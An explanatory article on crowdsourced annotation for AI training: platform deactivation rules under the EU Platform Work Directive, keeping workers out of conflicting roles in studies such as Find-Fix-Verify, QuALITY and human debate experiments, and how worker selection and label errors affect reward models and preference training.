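Requesters and platforms have reasons to act quickly and explain little. A careless worker keeps adding bad labels to the data until they are removed. Moss and Litman point out that researchers whose ethics boards don't allow rejections need some other protection. A full explanation can also reveal which items were gold. Amazon said that some of its loudest critics were people it had suspended for fraud or other abuse. Some workers also want stricter enforcement. Liu, Cai and colleagues quote a Reddit user who claimed to have earned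 almost $2,000 on the labeling platform Outlier and complained about people who cheated and then protested when they lost their access and pay.

### New rules in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, would limit how platforms handle decisions to remove or block workers. It covers work people do in the EU, including online work, through platforms that use automated monitoring or decision-making, wherever the company is based. Its rules on automated management also protect the self-employed.

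Platforms must disclose the grounds on which their automated systems restrict accounts or refuse payment. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. When an automated system makes or supports such a decision, or a decision to refuse payment, the worker gets written reasons and can discuss them with a contact person. Workers can also have their ratings sent to another company, an option Mechanical Turk workers could have used when the site closed.

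A labeling platform whose software automatically closed accounts after a second failed gold item would break these rules. An arrangement like the one in PrivacyAlign, where a model flags people and a person decides, is closer to what the directive requires. A single requester's exclusion tag is harder to classify, because the duties fall on the platform and losing one requester's tasks may be less serious than losing an account.

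EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Just before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reported that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the necessary laws. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (Stawiska, 2026) put the final number at four out of 27 and reported that unions feared other countries would use the opportunity to weaken their existing labor laws.

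## How can a task flow stop one person from taking conflicting roles?

Requesters sometimes have to turn away people whose work is excellent. Someone who has written a quiz question is a poor choice to check it, however careful they are, because they already think their answer is right. Role exclusion is a rule that a worker who has taken one role may not take another. Requesters use it to prevent four kinds of conflict:

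- A worker judges their own work and has a reason to approve it.
- A worker judges a question after seeing the hidden answer, so the judgment reflects what they remember.
- A worker repeats a task meant for first-time participants and does it differently because of practice.
- A worker labels both the data that train a model and the data that test it, so the test partly measures how well the model has learned that worker's habits.

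### Find-Fix-Verify

An influential early example is *Soylent*, a Microsoft Word add-in that Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) built to send text to Mechanical Turk workers for editing. In their experience, about 30% of the results from open-ended tasks were poor. Some workers did as little as possible, like the one who inserted a single character when asked to proofread a paragraph full of errors. Others did too much, like the one who replaced one adjective with ten.

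Their solution, Find-Fix-Verify, splits the job into three stages. To shorten a paragraph, it works like this:

1. Find: Ten workers mark passages that could be shorter. The software keeps any passage that at least 20% of them marked.
2. Fix: Five workers see one of those passages highlighted and rewrite it.
3. Verify: Five new workers flag rewrites that have bad grammar or change the meaning, and a majority vote removes them.

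Separating the first two stages stops lazy workers from choosing the easiest problem to fix. The software also barred workers in the Fix stage from the Verify stage, so nobody could vote for their own rewrite.

Bernstein and colleagues graded 126 rewrites and found 37 ungrammatical. The Verify stage removed 19 of those but also 15 good rewrites, which left 18 bad ones among 92 and lowered the share of bad rewrites from 29% to 20%. These figures cover the whole stage, so they don't isolate the effect of barring authors from voting on their own rewrites. As a rough estimate, if each of five voters has a 50% chance of flagging a bad rewrite, a majority will flag it half the time, which is close to the observed 19 of 37. If one of the five is the author and always approves, three of the other four have to flag it, and the chance drops to 31%.

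The third stage accounted for $0.38 of the $1.41 that an average paragraph cost. Time was a bigger problem, because the median job took about two minutes of work across all three stages but 18.5 minutes of waiting for workers to accept the tasks. Barring people from a stage leaves fewer who can take it, which can only lengthen the wait. To keep jobs moving, the software went ahead after a time limit if at least three people had finished Fix or Verify.

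### A writer, a checker and a judge

Suppose a requester wants to know whether people can use two opposing arguments to answer a question about a story they haven't read. A writer reads the story and writes a question, a right answer, a wrong answer and an argument for each answer. A checker reads the story and confirms which answer is right. A judge sees only the question, the answers and the arguments, and picks an answer.

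On Mechanical Turk, the requester could have kept these roles apart with three tags:

| Task | Tag the worker gets | Requirement | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Wrote | None | |
| Checking | Checked | "Wrote" DoesNotExist | Writers might check their own questions |
| Judging | Judged | "Wrote" DoesNotExist and "Checked" DoesNotExist | Writers and checkers have read the stories |

Dana writes a question and gets the "Wrote" tag, which bars Dana from the checking and judging tasks. Eli checks the question and can no longer judge, but can still write. Farah judges it and can still take any of the three roles.

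Farah, a judge, has more freedom because each question reaches the judges last. If Farah becomes a checker next week, the questions will be new, but after checking even one, Farah can't go back to judging. Judges can move to other roles, but workers in those roles can't replace them, so a requester who is short of workers should be careful about offering judges other work.

The "Judged" tag bars people from a task only if the requester adds the requirement "Judged DoesNotExist" to that task. On the judging task, this requirement lets each person judge only once. If the requester trains a model on the judges' choices, adding the same requirement to a later evaluation task keeps those judges from testing the model.

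### Barring people from a project or from one item

The flow above bars Dana from judging any question in the project, even about stories Dana has never read. A narrower rule would bar Dana only from the stories Dana has worked on. The requester would create a tag for each story, such as "Seen story 17", give it to everyone who works on that story in any role, and open that story's tasks only to workers without the tag. A hundred stories would need a hundred tags, but each task would check for only one, so Amazon's limit of ten requirements wouldn't matter.

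The choice affects how many people the requester needs. Suppose there are 100 stories with one question each. Each question needs one writer for an hour, two checkers for half an hour each, and five judges for five minutes each. That comes to about 242 hours of work, and nobody can work more than 40 hours. These are the smallest teams that could do it:

| Rule | People needed |
|---|---|
| No bar between roles | 7 |
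| Nobody takes two roles on the same story | 8 |
| Everyone keeps one role for the whole project | 11 |
| Everyone keeps one role, and each judge judges once | 506 |

Under the rule for single stories, eight people work on every story and take turns in the roles, and each person works about 30 hours. When everyone keeps one role, the three writers and three checkers work about 33 hours each, while the five judges have only about eight hours of work each and can't help the others. Using each judge only once costs far more than either rule.

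The narrower rule assumes that everyone can do every job, but good judges may be poor writers. It also doesn't stop knowledge from carrying over from one story to the next. Someone who has spent a week writing plausible wrong answers may be unusually good at spotting other people's. Two workers who check each other's questions also have a reason to be lenient, unless the requester hides their names.

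### How people end up in two roles anyway

Tags work only if they are on a worker's record before that worker can open a conflicting task. Suppose the requester's software adds tags every night. If Dana submits a question at noon and two checkers approve it by two o'clock, Dana can judge it at three. In a flow like Find-Fix-Verify, where a stage may last 20 minutes, nightly tagging would almost always be too late.

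The requester can keep each stage closed until everyone from the previous stage has a tag, but this takes time. Assigning roles in advance is better. For instance, workers apply to be writers and get the "Wrote" tag before they see a story.

Assigning roles in advance also covers people who read a story and then leave. If Eli opens the checking task, reads the story and gives up, a requester who tags people only when they submit will miss him or her. Abandoning a task is common. In Kummerfeld's coreference experiment, 657 people opened the task and left without finishing. A preview that shows the story creates the same problem, because people can read it without accepting the task. In Mephisto, the framework by Urbanek and Ringshia, a task page can detect that a worker is only previewing and show something else.

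A worker can also have two tasks open at once. If a story has several questions, Eli could accept a judging task on one question, leave it open, and accept a checking task on another in a second browser tab. After reading the story, Eli could return to the first tab and pick the right answer. The platform would have checked Eli's record when Eli accepted the judging task, but the record was still empty then.

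To catch this, the requester can check when each worker ID first opened a story and discard any judgment submitted under that ID afterwards. The same check catches people who got through because their tag was applied late. The requester must pay for replacement judgments, so it is worth reserving some of the budget for them.

A person with a second account can get around all of these methods, because the two IDs look like two people. Preventing second accounts depends mainly on the platform's identity checks. But a requester can look for signs that judges know too much by asking them, before they see any arguments, how likely each answer is to be correct. If both answers are plausible, most judges should say something close to 50%.

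Even a few such judges can distort a small study. If judges who rely on the arguments are right 60% of the time, and one judge in ten already knows the answer, measured accuracy rises to 64%, which is a serious error in an experiment meant to detect a gain of five or ten points.

### Writers and validators in QuALITY

Requesters can also separate roles by hiring for them on different sites. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) did this for *QuALITY*, a dataset of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of up to 6,000 words. They hired 22 writers through Upwork, a freelancing site, most of them with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. The validators, who checked the questions, came from Mechanical Turk. Using separate sites makes accidental overlap unlikely without any tags. But the two sites don't share worker IDs, so a requester can't easily tell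 if someone has joined both.

Prospective validators read a passage of about 3,000 words and answered ten questions, two of which were deliberately ambiguous. To pass, they had to get all but one of the clear questions right, recognize at least one of the ambiguous ones, and accept at least half of the clear ones as clear. Of the 148 people who took the test, 45 passed. Everyone earned $5, and those who passed earned $5 more.

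The validators had two jobs. In speed validation, five people tried to answer each question with only 45 seconds to search the text. In untimed validation, three or five people read the whole text before answering. A question counted as hard if most of the speed validators got it wrong but the untimed validators agreed on an answer.

Pang and colleagues invited the same 45 people to do both the speed validation and the untimed work. This could have been a problem, because someone who has already read a story carefully can't fairly test what a person can find in it in 45 seconds. Putting speed validation first in each round gave some protection, since skimming a text probably does little harm to a later careful reading. If the untimed work had come first, the researchers would have needed to bar people from speed validation on texts they had already read.

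Writers had one vote on the answers to their own questions, but they could not overrule most of the validators. An answer needed more than half of all votes, counting the writer's. With three validators, that meant three of the four votes, so at least two validators had to support it. A writer could still block an answer by creating a tie, in which case the researchers dropped the question.

To measure human accuracy on a sample of 20 texts, the researchers recruited three people per question and barred anyone who had already worked on that text. These people's answers did not count toward the answer key. Their majority answer was right 93.5% of the time. Testing the original validators instead would have made the score too high, because their votes had helped decide which answers were right.

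### Practice changed which questions counted as hard

The speed validators answered 39.5% of questions correctly in the first round and 58.4% in the last, probably because they found better ways to search the texts as they practiced. Removing some weak workers may also have helped. Accuracy rose even though the writers earned bonuses for questions that speed validators got wrong, which should have pushed it down.

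This affected the dataset, because a question counted as hard only if at least three of the five speed validators missed it. If every question were equally difficult and the validators worked independently, at least three of five would have missed a question 69% of the time in the first round but only 35% of the time in the last. A question could therefore fail to count as hard just because it came up late in the project.

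New validators in every round would have prevented this. But with a pass rate of 30%, finding another 45 would have meant testing about 150 more people, at a cost of nearly $1,000 before fees.

### Keeping debate judges from knowing the answer

Research on debate needs judges who don't know the answer. Debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. Experiments testing debate often use human debaters, and several take their questions from QuALITY.

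In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers on Upwork to argue for right and wrong answers, using quotes from the text as support. They recruited judges from Mechanical Turk, where 249 of 400 people passed a reading test and 194 went on to do the work. The judges had 90 seconds to answer each question and could search the full text. Some saw only the text, some also saw the quotes, and some saw the text, the quotes and the arguments.

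Quotes helped judges answer correctly, but adding arguments brought no further improvement. On the half or so of the questions that had the most tempting wrong answers, judges were right 68% of the time with the text alone, 73% with quotes, and 72% with quotes and arguments.

No judge saw the same question under two of these conditions, because a judge who had read the arguments might remember them when answering the question again without them. But judges could answer many different questions, and their accuracy rose by about four points with practice. The researchers therefore rotated each judge through the conditions in a balanced random order, so that practice would help all three about equally. Rotation is much cheaper than using each judge once, and it works well for comparing conditions. It would not have solved the problem in QuALITY, where each judgment helped to label a particular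 question.

The writers' bonuses depended on how many judges they persuaded, so they needed feedback while writing. A smaller group of judges gave this feedback, and the researchers left that group's judgments out of the main results.

For their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of counterarguments. This time they hired both writers and judges on Upwork, through separate job posts. They chose 10 writers (12 according to the paper's appendix) and 32 judges, then kept the 16 judges who did best in a pilot. Separate posts don't stop one person from applying for both jobs, but a requester who hires a few dozen people by hand can check the names.

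The arguments still didn't help. With ordinary incentives, judges who saw quotes but no arguments picked the right answer 75% of the time, compared with 72% for judges who also read both rounds of arguments. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

In both of these studies, judges could look through the text themselves, so their answers could depend on their own reading as well as the arguments. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges saw only the debaters' arguments and the short quotes the debaters chose to reveal, on average 3.5% of the story. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single person argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Withholding the text may not explain why debate did better here than in the earlier studies, because the debaters were also more skilled, the judges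 could ask them questions, and the comparison was different.

The same 19 people served as both debaters and judges, so debaters couldn't be barred from judging throughout the project. Each person could judge only one question per story, because a debate about one question can reveal the answer to another. Participants also couldn't see who else was in a debate until they had filled out a feedback form.

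This seems to have worked. Before the debate began, judges gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of cases, so very few can have known the answer. It helped that the stories were old science fiction, with plots nobody could guess from general knowledge. However, six of the 19 participants were on the research team and knew what the study was testing, and a rule about stories could not prevent that.

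*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) kept its 30 human judges from reading the texts. The researchers screened the judges by how well they agreed with one another and explained their choices. They deliberately did not use the correct answers for screening, because keeping only the judges who were most often right would have raised the accuracy they were trying to measure.

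Requesters can't hide the answer in the same way when questions are about the real world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges assessed claims about COVID-19 without access to the scientific articles behind them, but they could have read about the subject elsewhere. The researchers therefore compared each judge's opinion before and after the debate.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also recorded judges' opinions before and after debates, this time about little-known scientific and technological developments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. They let each person judge only one debate, to prevent it from influencing the person's view of the next. The five human experiments therefore needed 507 people for 507 decisions, whereas Michael and colleagues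 ran 413 sessions with 19 people.

### Separating training workers from evaluation workers

If the same people produce a model's training data and its test data, the model can do well by learning those people's habits. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) looked for this using BERT, a language model from 2018, and three datasets in which workers had written the questions or sentences.

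First, they attached the writer's ID to every example. An ID contains no information about the answer to a question, but the model's accuracy rose on all three datasets. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, it rose from 52.2% to 56.4%. The gain on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could have been chance. The model could also recognize some of the busiest writers from their text alone. One person had written 24% of OpenBookQA, and the model identified that person's questions with an F-score of 0.8.

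The researchers then tested the model on writers whose work it had never seen. They held out five groups of five OpenBookQA writers, one group at a time, and compared the results with those on random question sets of the same size. Accuracy was lower for every group, by 12 to 23 points, though the individual figures are imprecise because each group had written only about 45 to 130 questions. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for some groups and rose for others.

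Geva and colleagues tested whether some writers had just written harder questions. They moved 10% to 30% of a prolific writer's examples into the training data and tested the model on the rest. Accuracy quickly rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which would be surprising if the questions were just hard. It barely changed on MNLI, which had 380 writers and about 400,000 examples.

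Geva and colleagues recommend using different people for training and test data. Pang and colleagues came close to this in QuALITY by minimizing the overlap between the writers of the training and test questions. The findings are also a reason not to give all the writing to a few people, which happens when everyone keeps one role for a whole project. In the example with 100 stories, three people would write all the questions if roles were fixed, compared with eight if people could change roles between stories.

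Workers who choose between two answers leave less of a personal style in the data than workers who write, but a reward model can still learn their tastes. To measure this for InstructGPT, OpenAI split the workers who labeled its training data into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by workers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by workers in the held-out group. Guessing would get 50%, so the models' advantage over chance was about an eighth smaller for new workers.

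The second group of workers, who had produced no training data, also strongly preferred the finished model to GPT-3. OpenAI applied the same principle to the customers who had supplied the prompts, so no customer could have prompts in both the training data and the test data.

Holding people out this way can detect a model that has learned the habits of particular workers, but it can't detect habits that both groups share, which is a risk when both come from the same vendors. Because the second group was unscreened, OpenAI also couldn't have told whether any difference between the two groups' preferences came from the training data or the screening.

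## Does stricter selection of workers produce a better model?

Nearly all the research on selecting workers examines the quality of their labels, not of the models trained on them. There seems to be no published study that changes only how strictly a requester selects workers, trains a model on each group's labels and compares the models. The available evidence comes from a simple theory of random mistakes, a 2020 project in which OpenAI tried leaving out its weaker workers, and experiments in which software reverses some of the labels before training.

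### How much a random mistake costs

The loss that trains a reward model comes from the Bradley-Terry model of preference, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores:

$$p = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Suppose workers record the opposite of their real preference on a random share e of pairs. A then wins when someone prefers A and records it correctly, or prefers B and records it wrongly:

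$$(1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

Random mistakes pull every preference toward 50%. The distance from 50% shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e, while the luck involved in sampling people stays about the same. To reach the same certainty, a requester therefore needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. This table shows what happens when 60% of careful people prefer A, and how many labels it takes before A's lead exceeds the usual 95% margin of error:

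| Share of labels reversed | Observed preference for A | Labels needed | Factor from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 92 | 1 |
| 10% | 58% | 146 | 1.6 |
| 25% | 55% | 380 | 4 |
| 40% | 52% | 2,400 | 25 |

*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor for a version of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model. The proof covers a simplified kind of language model and assumes that the developer knows e.

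Workers seldom reverse a preference outright, but many guess. A guess is right half the time, so someone who guesses on 20% of pairs reverses about 10% of them. If the software shuffled the answers, Ben, who clicked the first one every time, would reverse 50% of pairs, and his labels would carry no information.

### Mistakes that workers share

Mistakes that workers share can turn a losing answer into a winner, which random mistakes never do as long as the error rate e is below 50%. Suppose 40% of careful people prefer the longer of two answers, but a quarter of the workers always pick the longer one without reading. The longer answer then gets 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 55% of the votes and wins. If workers instead reversed a quarter of their labels at random, it would get 45% and still lose. Buying more labels makes the reward model more likely to learn whichever result the workers tend to give,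 which is the wrong one when a quarter of them share this shortcut.

Workers probably shared a shortcut in Ziegler and colleagues' project, where some seemed to favor copied sentences, and in *A Needle in a Haystack*, where the allow-list workers agreed with one another but not with the experts. Adding more workers from the same pool would not have helped in either case. Selection can help if the entrance test screens out people who use the shortcut, but a test whose answer key rewards the shortcut will admit them.

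Shared errors can also come from the requester's own software. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset was released.

### Three ways to spend the same money

A requester worried about mistakes can select workers more strictly, have several people label each pair, or accept the mistakes and label more pairs. The requester can compare these options by multiplying the number of labels by (1 − 2e)², which gives the equivalent number of error-free labels.

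Suppose a requester has $7,500, a label costs 25 cents, and ordinary workers get 20% of labels wrong at random. Stricter selection costs $1,500 in tests:

| Use of the money | Pairs labeled | Share wrong | Worth in error-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 30,000 | 20% | 10,800 |
| Majority of three labels per pair | 10,000 | 10.4% | 6,270 |
| Tests that lower errors to 10% | 24,000 | 10% | 15,360 |
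| Tests that lower errors to 15% | 24,000 | 15% | 11,760 |
| Tests that lower errors to 18% | 24,000 | 18% | 9,830 |

Stricter selection is worth the money here only if the tests bring the error rate below about 16.5%. The cost of testing matters less in a long project, because the same people can keep working. With ten times the budget and the same $1,500 of tests, lowering the error rate to 19.7% would be enough.

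Majority voting does worst. Under this formula, three labels on one pair, combined by majority vote, are worth at most three quarters of what they would be worth on separate pairs. The comparison assumes that new pairs cost almost nothing, which is true when a model writes the answers and prompts are plentiful. Several labels per pair make more sense when prompts are scarce, when the labels will serve as a test set or gold items, or when the requester needs to measure agreement.

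A reward model could also learn from repeated labels which questions divide people, but standard training makes little use of this. Zhang and colleagues, who counted the diverging preferences in MultiPref, trained some reward models on the combined label for each pair and others on every worker's separate label. Both kinds of model scored the two responses in a disputed pair about as far apart as those in a pair on which people agreed.

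Collecting more pairs also has limited benefit. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 pairs, and each doubling raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, the best option in the table would beat the first row by only about half a point. The choice of pairs can matter much more. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, report one case where a reward model trained on 10,000 examples from a safety dataset was better than one trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers.

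### What happened when OpenAI left workers out

Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Ziegler and colleagues' project, set out to fix its problems. The earlier team had found that its workers judged quality differently from the researchers, so the new team kept in much closer contact with its workers.

The researchers recruited people through Upwork and two labeling companies and paid them by the hour. During paid training, workers sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only people who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough could stay. Between 10% and 20% of each person's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the team could measure agreement during the work. The team also answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and video calls, and fired the lowest performers.

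Across the training data, workers agreed with the researchers about 73% of the time. On the part with enough shared comparisons, a single worker agreed with them 72% of the time and the majority of three workers 77%. If the workers' errors were independent and all comparisons equally hard, the majority should have done better:

$$0.72^3 + 3(0.72^2)(0.28) \approx 0.81$$

Shared mistakes could explain the shortfall, but so could a mixture of easy and hard comparisons, because voting helps very little on comparisons that are nearly toss-ups. If workers match the researchers 90% of the time on half of the comparisons and 54% on the other half, the average is 72%, and a majority of three reaches 77% without any shared mistakes.

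The team usually bought one label per comparison to cover more comparisons, and its own numbers support that choice. If disagreement with the researchers counts as error, a label that is 77% accurate is worth about 1.5 times as much in the formula as one that is 72% accurate, but it costs three times as much.

Stiennon and colleagues also tried removing labels, and report that this "generally hurt reward model accuracy". Workers had marked how confident they were in each choice, and their less confident labels were less useful, but the reward model still did better with them than without them. Leaving out the workers who agreed less with the researchers did not help either. Anthropic later chose not to filter its workers by agreement.

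The formula may explain why dropping these workers didn't help. A small batch of weaker labels adds data but lowers its average quality. It helps overall if its accuracy exceeds guessing by more than half the average margin. The average worker agreed with the researchers 73% of the time, 23 points above guessing, so the break-even point is about 61.5%. Even on the hardest comparisons, the least proficient workers agreed with the researchers about 65% of the time. The researchers' own inconsistency doesn't change this result much, because it lowers both margins by the same proportion.

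However, this is weak evidence against entrance tests. The weakest applicants had already failed the training or lost their jobs, so the team was choosing among people it had already selected once. The team also removed labels it had already paid for, which left it with less data. A requester who rejects weak applicants at the start can spend that money on better workers' labels instead. The team gives no figures for these attempts, and it measured the accuracy of the reward model, not the quality of the finished summaries.

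### Experiments that reverse labels on purpose

Researchers can control the error rate exactly by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" answers on some pairs in an existing dataset. Wu did this with the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, using reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and repeated each condition with several random seeds.

Reversing 10% of labels lowered accuracy on unaltered test pairs by only 0.9 points. The small model's accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% of labels reversed, and didn't fall to chance until 50% were. But the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers shrank much sooner, halving when about 16% of the labels were wrong for the small model and 33% for the larger one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap would halve at 25% for close pairs and about 19% for pairs on which 90% of people agree, so the results roughly match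 the theory.

Accuracy doesn't show this because it only counts which answer scores higher. With 10% of labels reversed, the model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently, but many of these changes canceled out in the total. Wrong labels also made scores follow superficial features more closely. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were reversed, so a model that had learned nothing about preferences still tended to rank longer answers higher.

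Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern on four datasets. They conclude that reward models remain unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong, but with 30% reversed, their models kept only 79% to 95% of their best accuracy. The 79% came from a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 79% of it means being right about 55% of the time, close to guessing. On UltraFeedback, no model fell below 93% of its best.

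*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) covers ratings with more than two levels. When 25% of the labels were randomly corrupted, the average score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 0.843 to 0.804. Corrupting all of them lowered it to 0.532, about the level of chance, which suggests that corrupted labels were replaced with random ones. On two-way choices, replacing 25% of labels at random would reverse only about 12.5%, so the result looks more robust than it is. Systematic shifts in the ratings had little effect, with scores from 0.808 to 0.846. An error that all workers share, such as being equally harsh, can be harmless if the better answer still gets the higher rating.

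Some studies go on to train the language model. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, an early language model, learn to write positive movie reviews from 10,000 pairs, and scored the results for positivity from 0 to 1:

| Training method | Original labels | 40% reversed | 40% reversed, with a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

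The correction changes the loss to allow for the known error rate. It recovered nearly all the lost performance without any extra labels, although by the formula, 40% errors should require 25 times as many. The task was very easy, so the researchers probably had far more labels than they needed. Real requesters also have to estimate the error rate, and the correction assumes that mistakes are equally likely on every pair.

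Labeling errors usually aren't spread evenly across pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance that a label is reversed as depending on features of the pair, such as length. It finds that models trained with DPO or a related method quickly lose accuracy and write worse answers as reversals become more common. Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gap in score and, in a separate test, on the 30% with the largest. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward model's ability to separate good answers from bad, while reversing the clear ones left it largely intact. This is an extreme test, because even careless workers get about half of the close pairs right.

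Real workers do seem to hold their views on such pairs loosely. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 Prolific workers with approval rates of at least 95% chose between answers and then explained some of their choices. On four of the 20 pairs, the page showed them the answer they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. The workers did not object in 91% of these cases, and 39 of the 50 never objected. Their explanations for these switched answers were as long as those for their real choices and took as much time to write.

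Wu treats these cases as corrupted labels, which goes too far, since ordinary labeling software doesn't swap a worker's answer after they choose it. But the result is a problem for requesters who use written reasons to check workers, because someone can write a sensible reason for a choice they never made.

### Sending people only the hard pairs

If most pairs are easy, a requester can let a model label them and save the human workers for the rest. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested this on HH-RLHF and on the Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' project. Their method has four steps:

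1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labels every pair.
2. A reward model learns from those labels, then scores the same pairs. Where its scores strongly support GPT-4o's label, the label is probably right.
3. People label some of the pairs on which the scores are weak or contradict GPT-4o. Where the contradiction is very strong, software simply reverses the label.
4. A new reward model learns from the human labels, counted four times each, and the safest of GPT-4o's labels. The process then repeats from the second step.

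The researchers ran these rounds on a quarter of the data and used the final reward model to label everything. On HH-RLHF, human labels for 6% of the full dataset raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On the summaries, 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. They then trained language models with DPO on each set of labels and had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compare the results with the starting model:

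| Source of the labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% human labels on hard pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing the pairs clearly mattered more than simply having a few human labels in the data. The lead over full human labeling is less certain because it is about two points on each dataset, with roughly 4,000 test prompts, and chance differences between training runs could account for some of it.

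The "human" labels are also partly artificial. Xu and colleagues collected no new labels for the experiment. They trained a reward model on the datasets' existing labels, reversed every label that conflicted with the model's predictions (25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in the summaries), and treated the result as the truth. Such labels would be easier for a reward model to learn than a real person's judgments, so 6% is probably optimistic.

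Reversing those labels raised the finished model's win rate on HH-RLHF from 51.0% to 55.7%. The 51.0% figure means that training on the workers' original labels hardly improved the starting model. Either many of the labels were wrong, or the workers' preferences differed from those of both the reward model and Claude.

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, use an even cheaper labeler. They train a model with as few as 125 million parameters on 20% to 30% of the human labels, use it to label the remaining pairs, and give more weight to the pairs on which it is confident. Larger models trained this way did better than models trained on human labels for the same pairs. However, a reward model judged which models did better, and each result comes from a single training run.

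These methods select which pairs people label, not which people label them, but they could let a requester spend more on choosing workers. If people label only 6% of the pairs, the requester could pay almost 17 times as much per label without spending more on human work overall. That could pay for experts, long entrance tests or a second opinion on each of those pairs. However, the workers would be labeling close calls, which entrance tests tend to leave out.

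### A more accurate reward model can be a worse teacher

Even if stricter selection makes the reward model more accurate, the language model trained against it may not improve. Stiennon and colleagues trained several versions of a summarizer against an early reward model, letting some drift further than others from the original. A little training improved the summaries. With more training, workers liked the summaries less while their predicted quality kept rising, and eventually people tended to reject the summaries that the reward model scored highest.

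Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) give another reason in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. If a language model writes three answers and the reward model scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, the order may be perfect, but training will shift the language model only slightly toward the best answer. Scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would shift it much more.

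Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the spread of scores across the answers that the language model is likely to write. They prove that the time needed to improve by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore at least doubles this lower limit on training time.

One test of the theory used an existing reward model as the true standard and trained five others to imitate it. A sixth was built to rank every pair correctly but give most answers similar scores. Each reward model was used to train a copy of the same 2.8-billion-parameter language model. The language model improved much more slowly with the sixth than with imitators that ranked only about two thirds of its own answers correctly. After one pass through the data, improvement by the true standard correlated at 0.83 with reward variance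 (the spread of a reward model's scores) and at −0.40 with accuracy. The average of the two measures had the strongest correlation, at 0.94.

The negative correlation arises partly because the researchers included a reward model they had designed to be accurate but unhelpful. Accuracy still matters in longer training, because a language model can learn to exploit an inaccurate reward model's mistakes. It is the only thing that matters when a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

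Wu tested that last method with the reward models trained on reversed labels. For each of 200 prompts, each model picked the best of up to 64 answers, and the model trained on the original labels scored the picks. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the picks improved on a random answer, and with 50% reversed they were no better. But every reward model scored its own picks higher as the number of answers grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress.

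Careless workers may slow down reinforcement learning by shrinking the gaps between scores, but these findings together don't show that they do. Razin and colleagues first put all their reward models on the same scale, which would undo the damage if wrong labels shrink every gap equally. The harm would have to come from losing the differences between the particular answers that the language model writes, and the label-reversal experiments don't measure those differences.

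### What a direct test would need

In label-reversal experiments, researchers take a finished dataset and use software to make some of the labels wrong. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) uses this design, reversing 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels. These experiments show how a given error rate affects the model, but not how much an entrance test would lower that rate or whether the people who pass would share some other bias.

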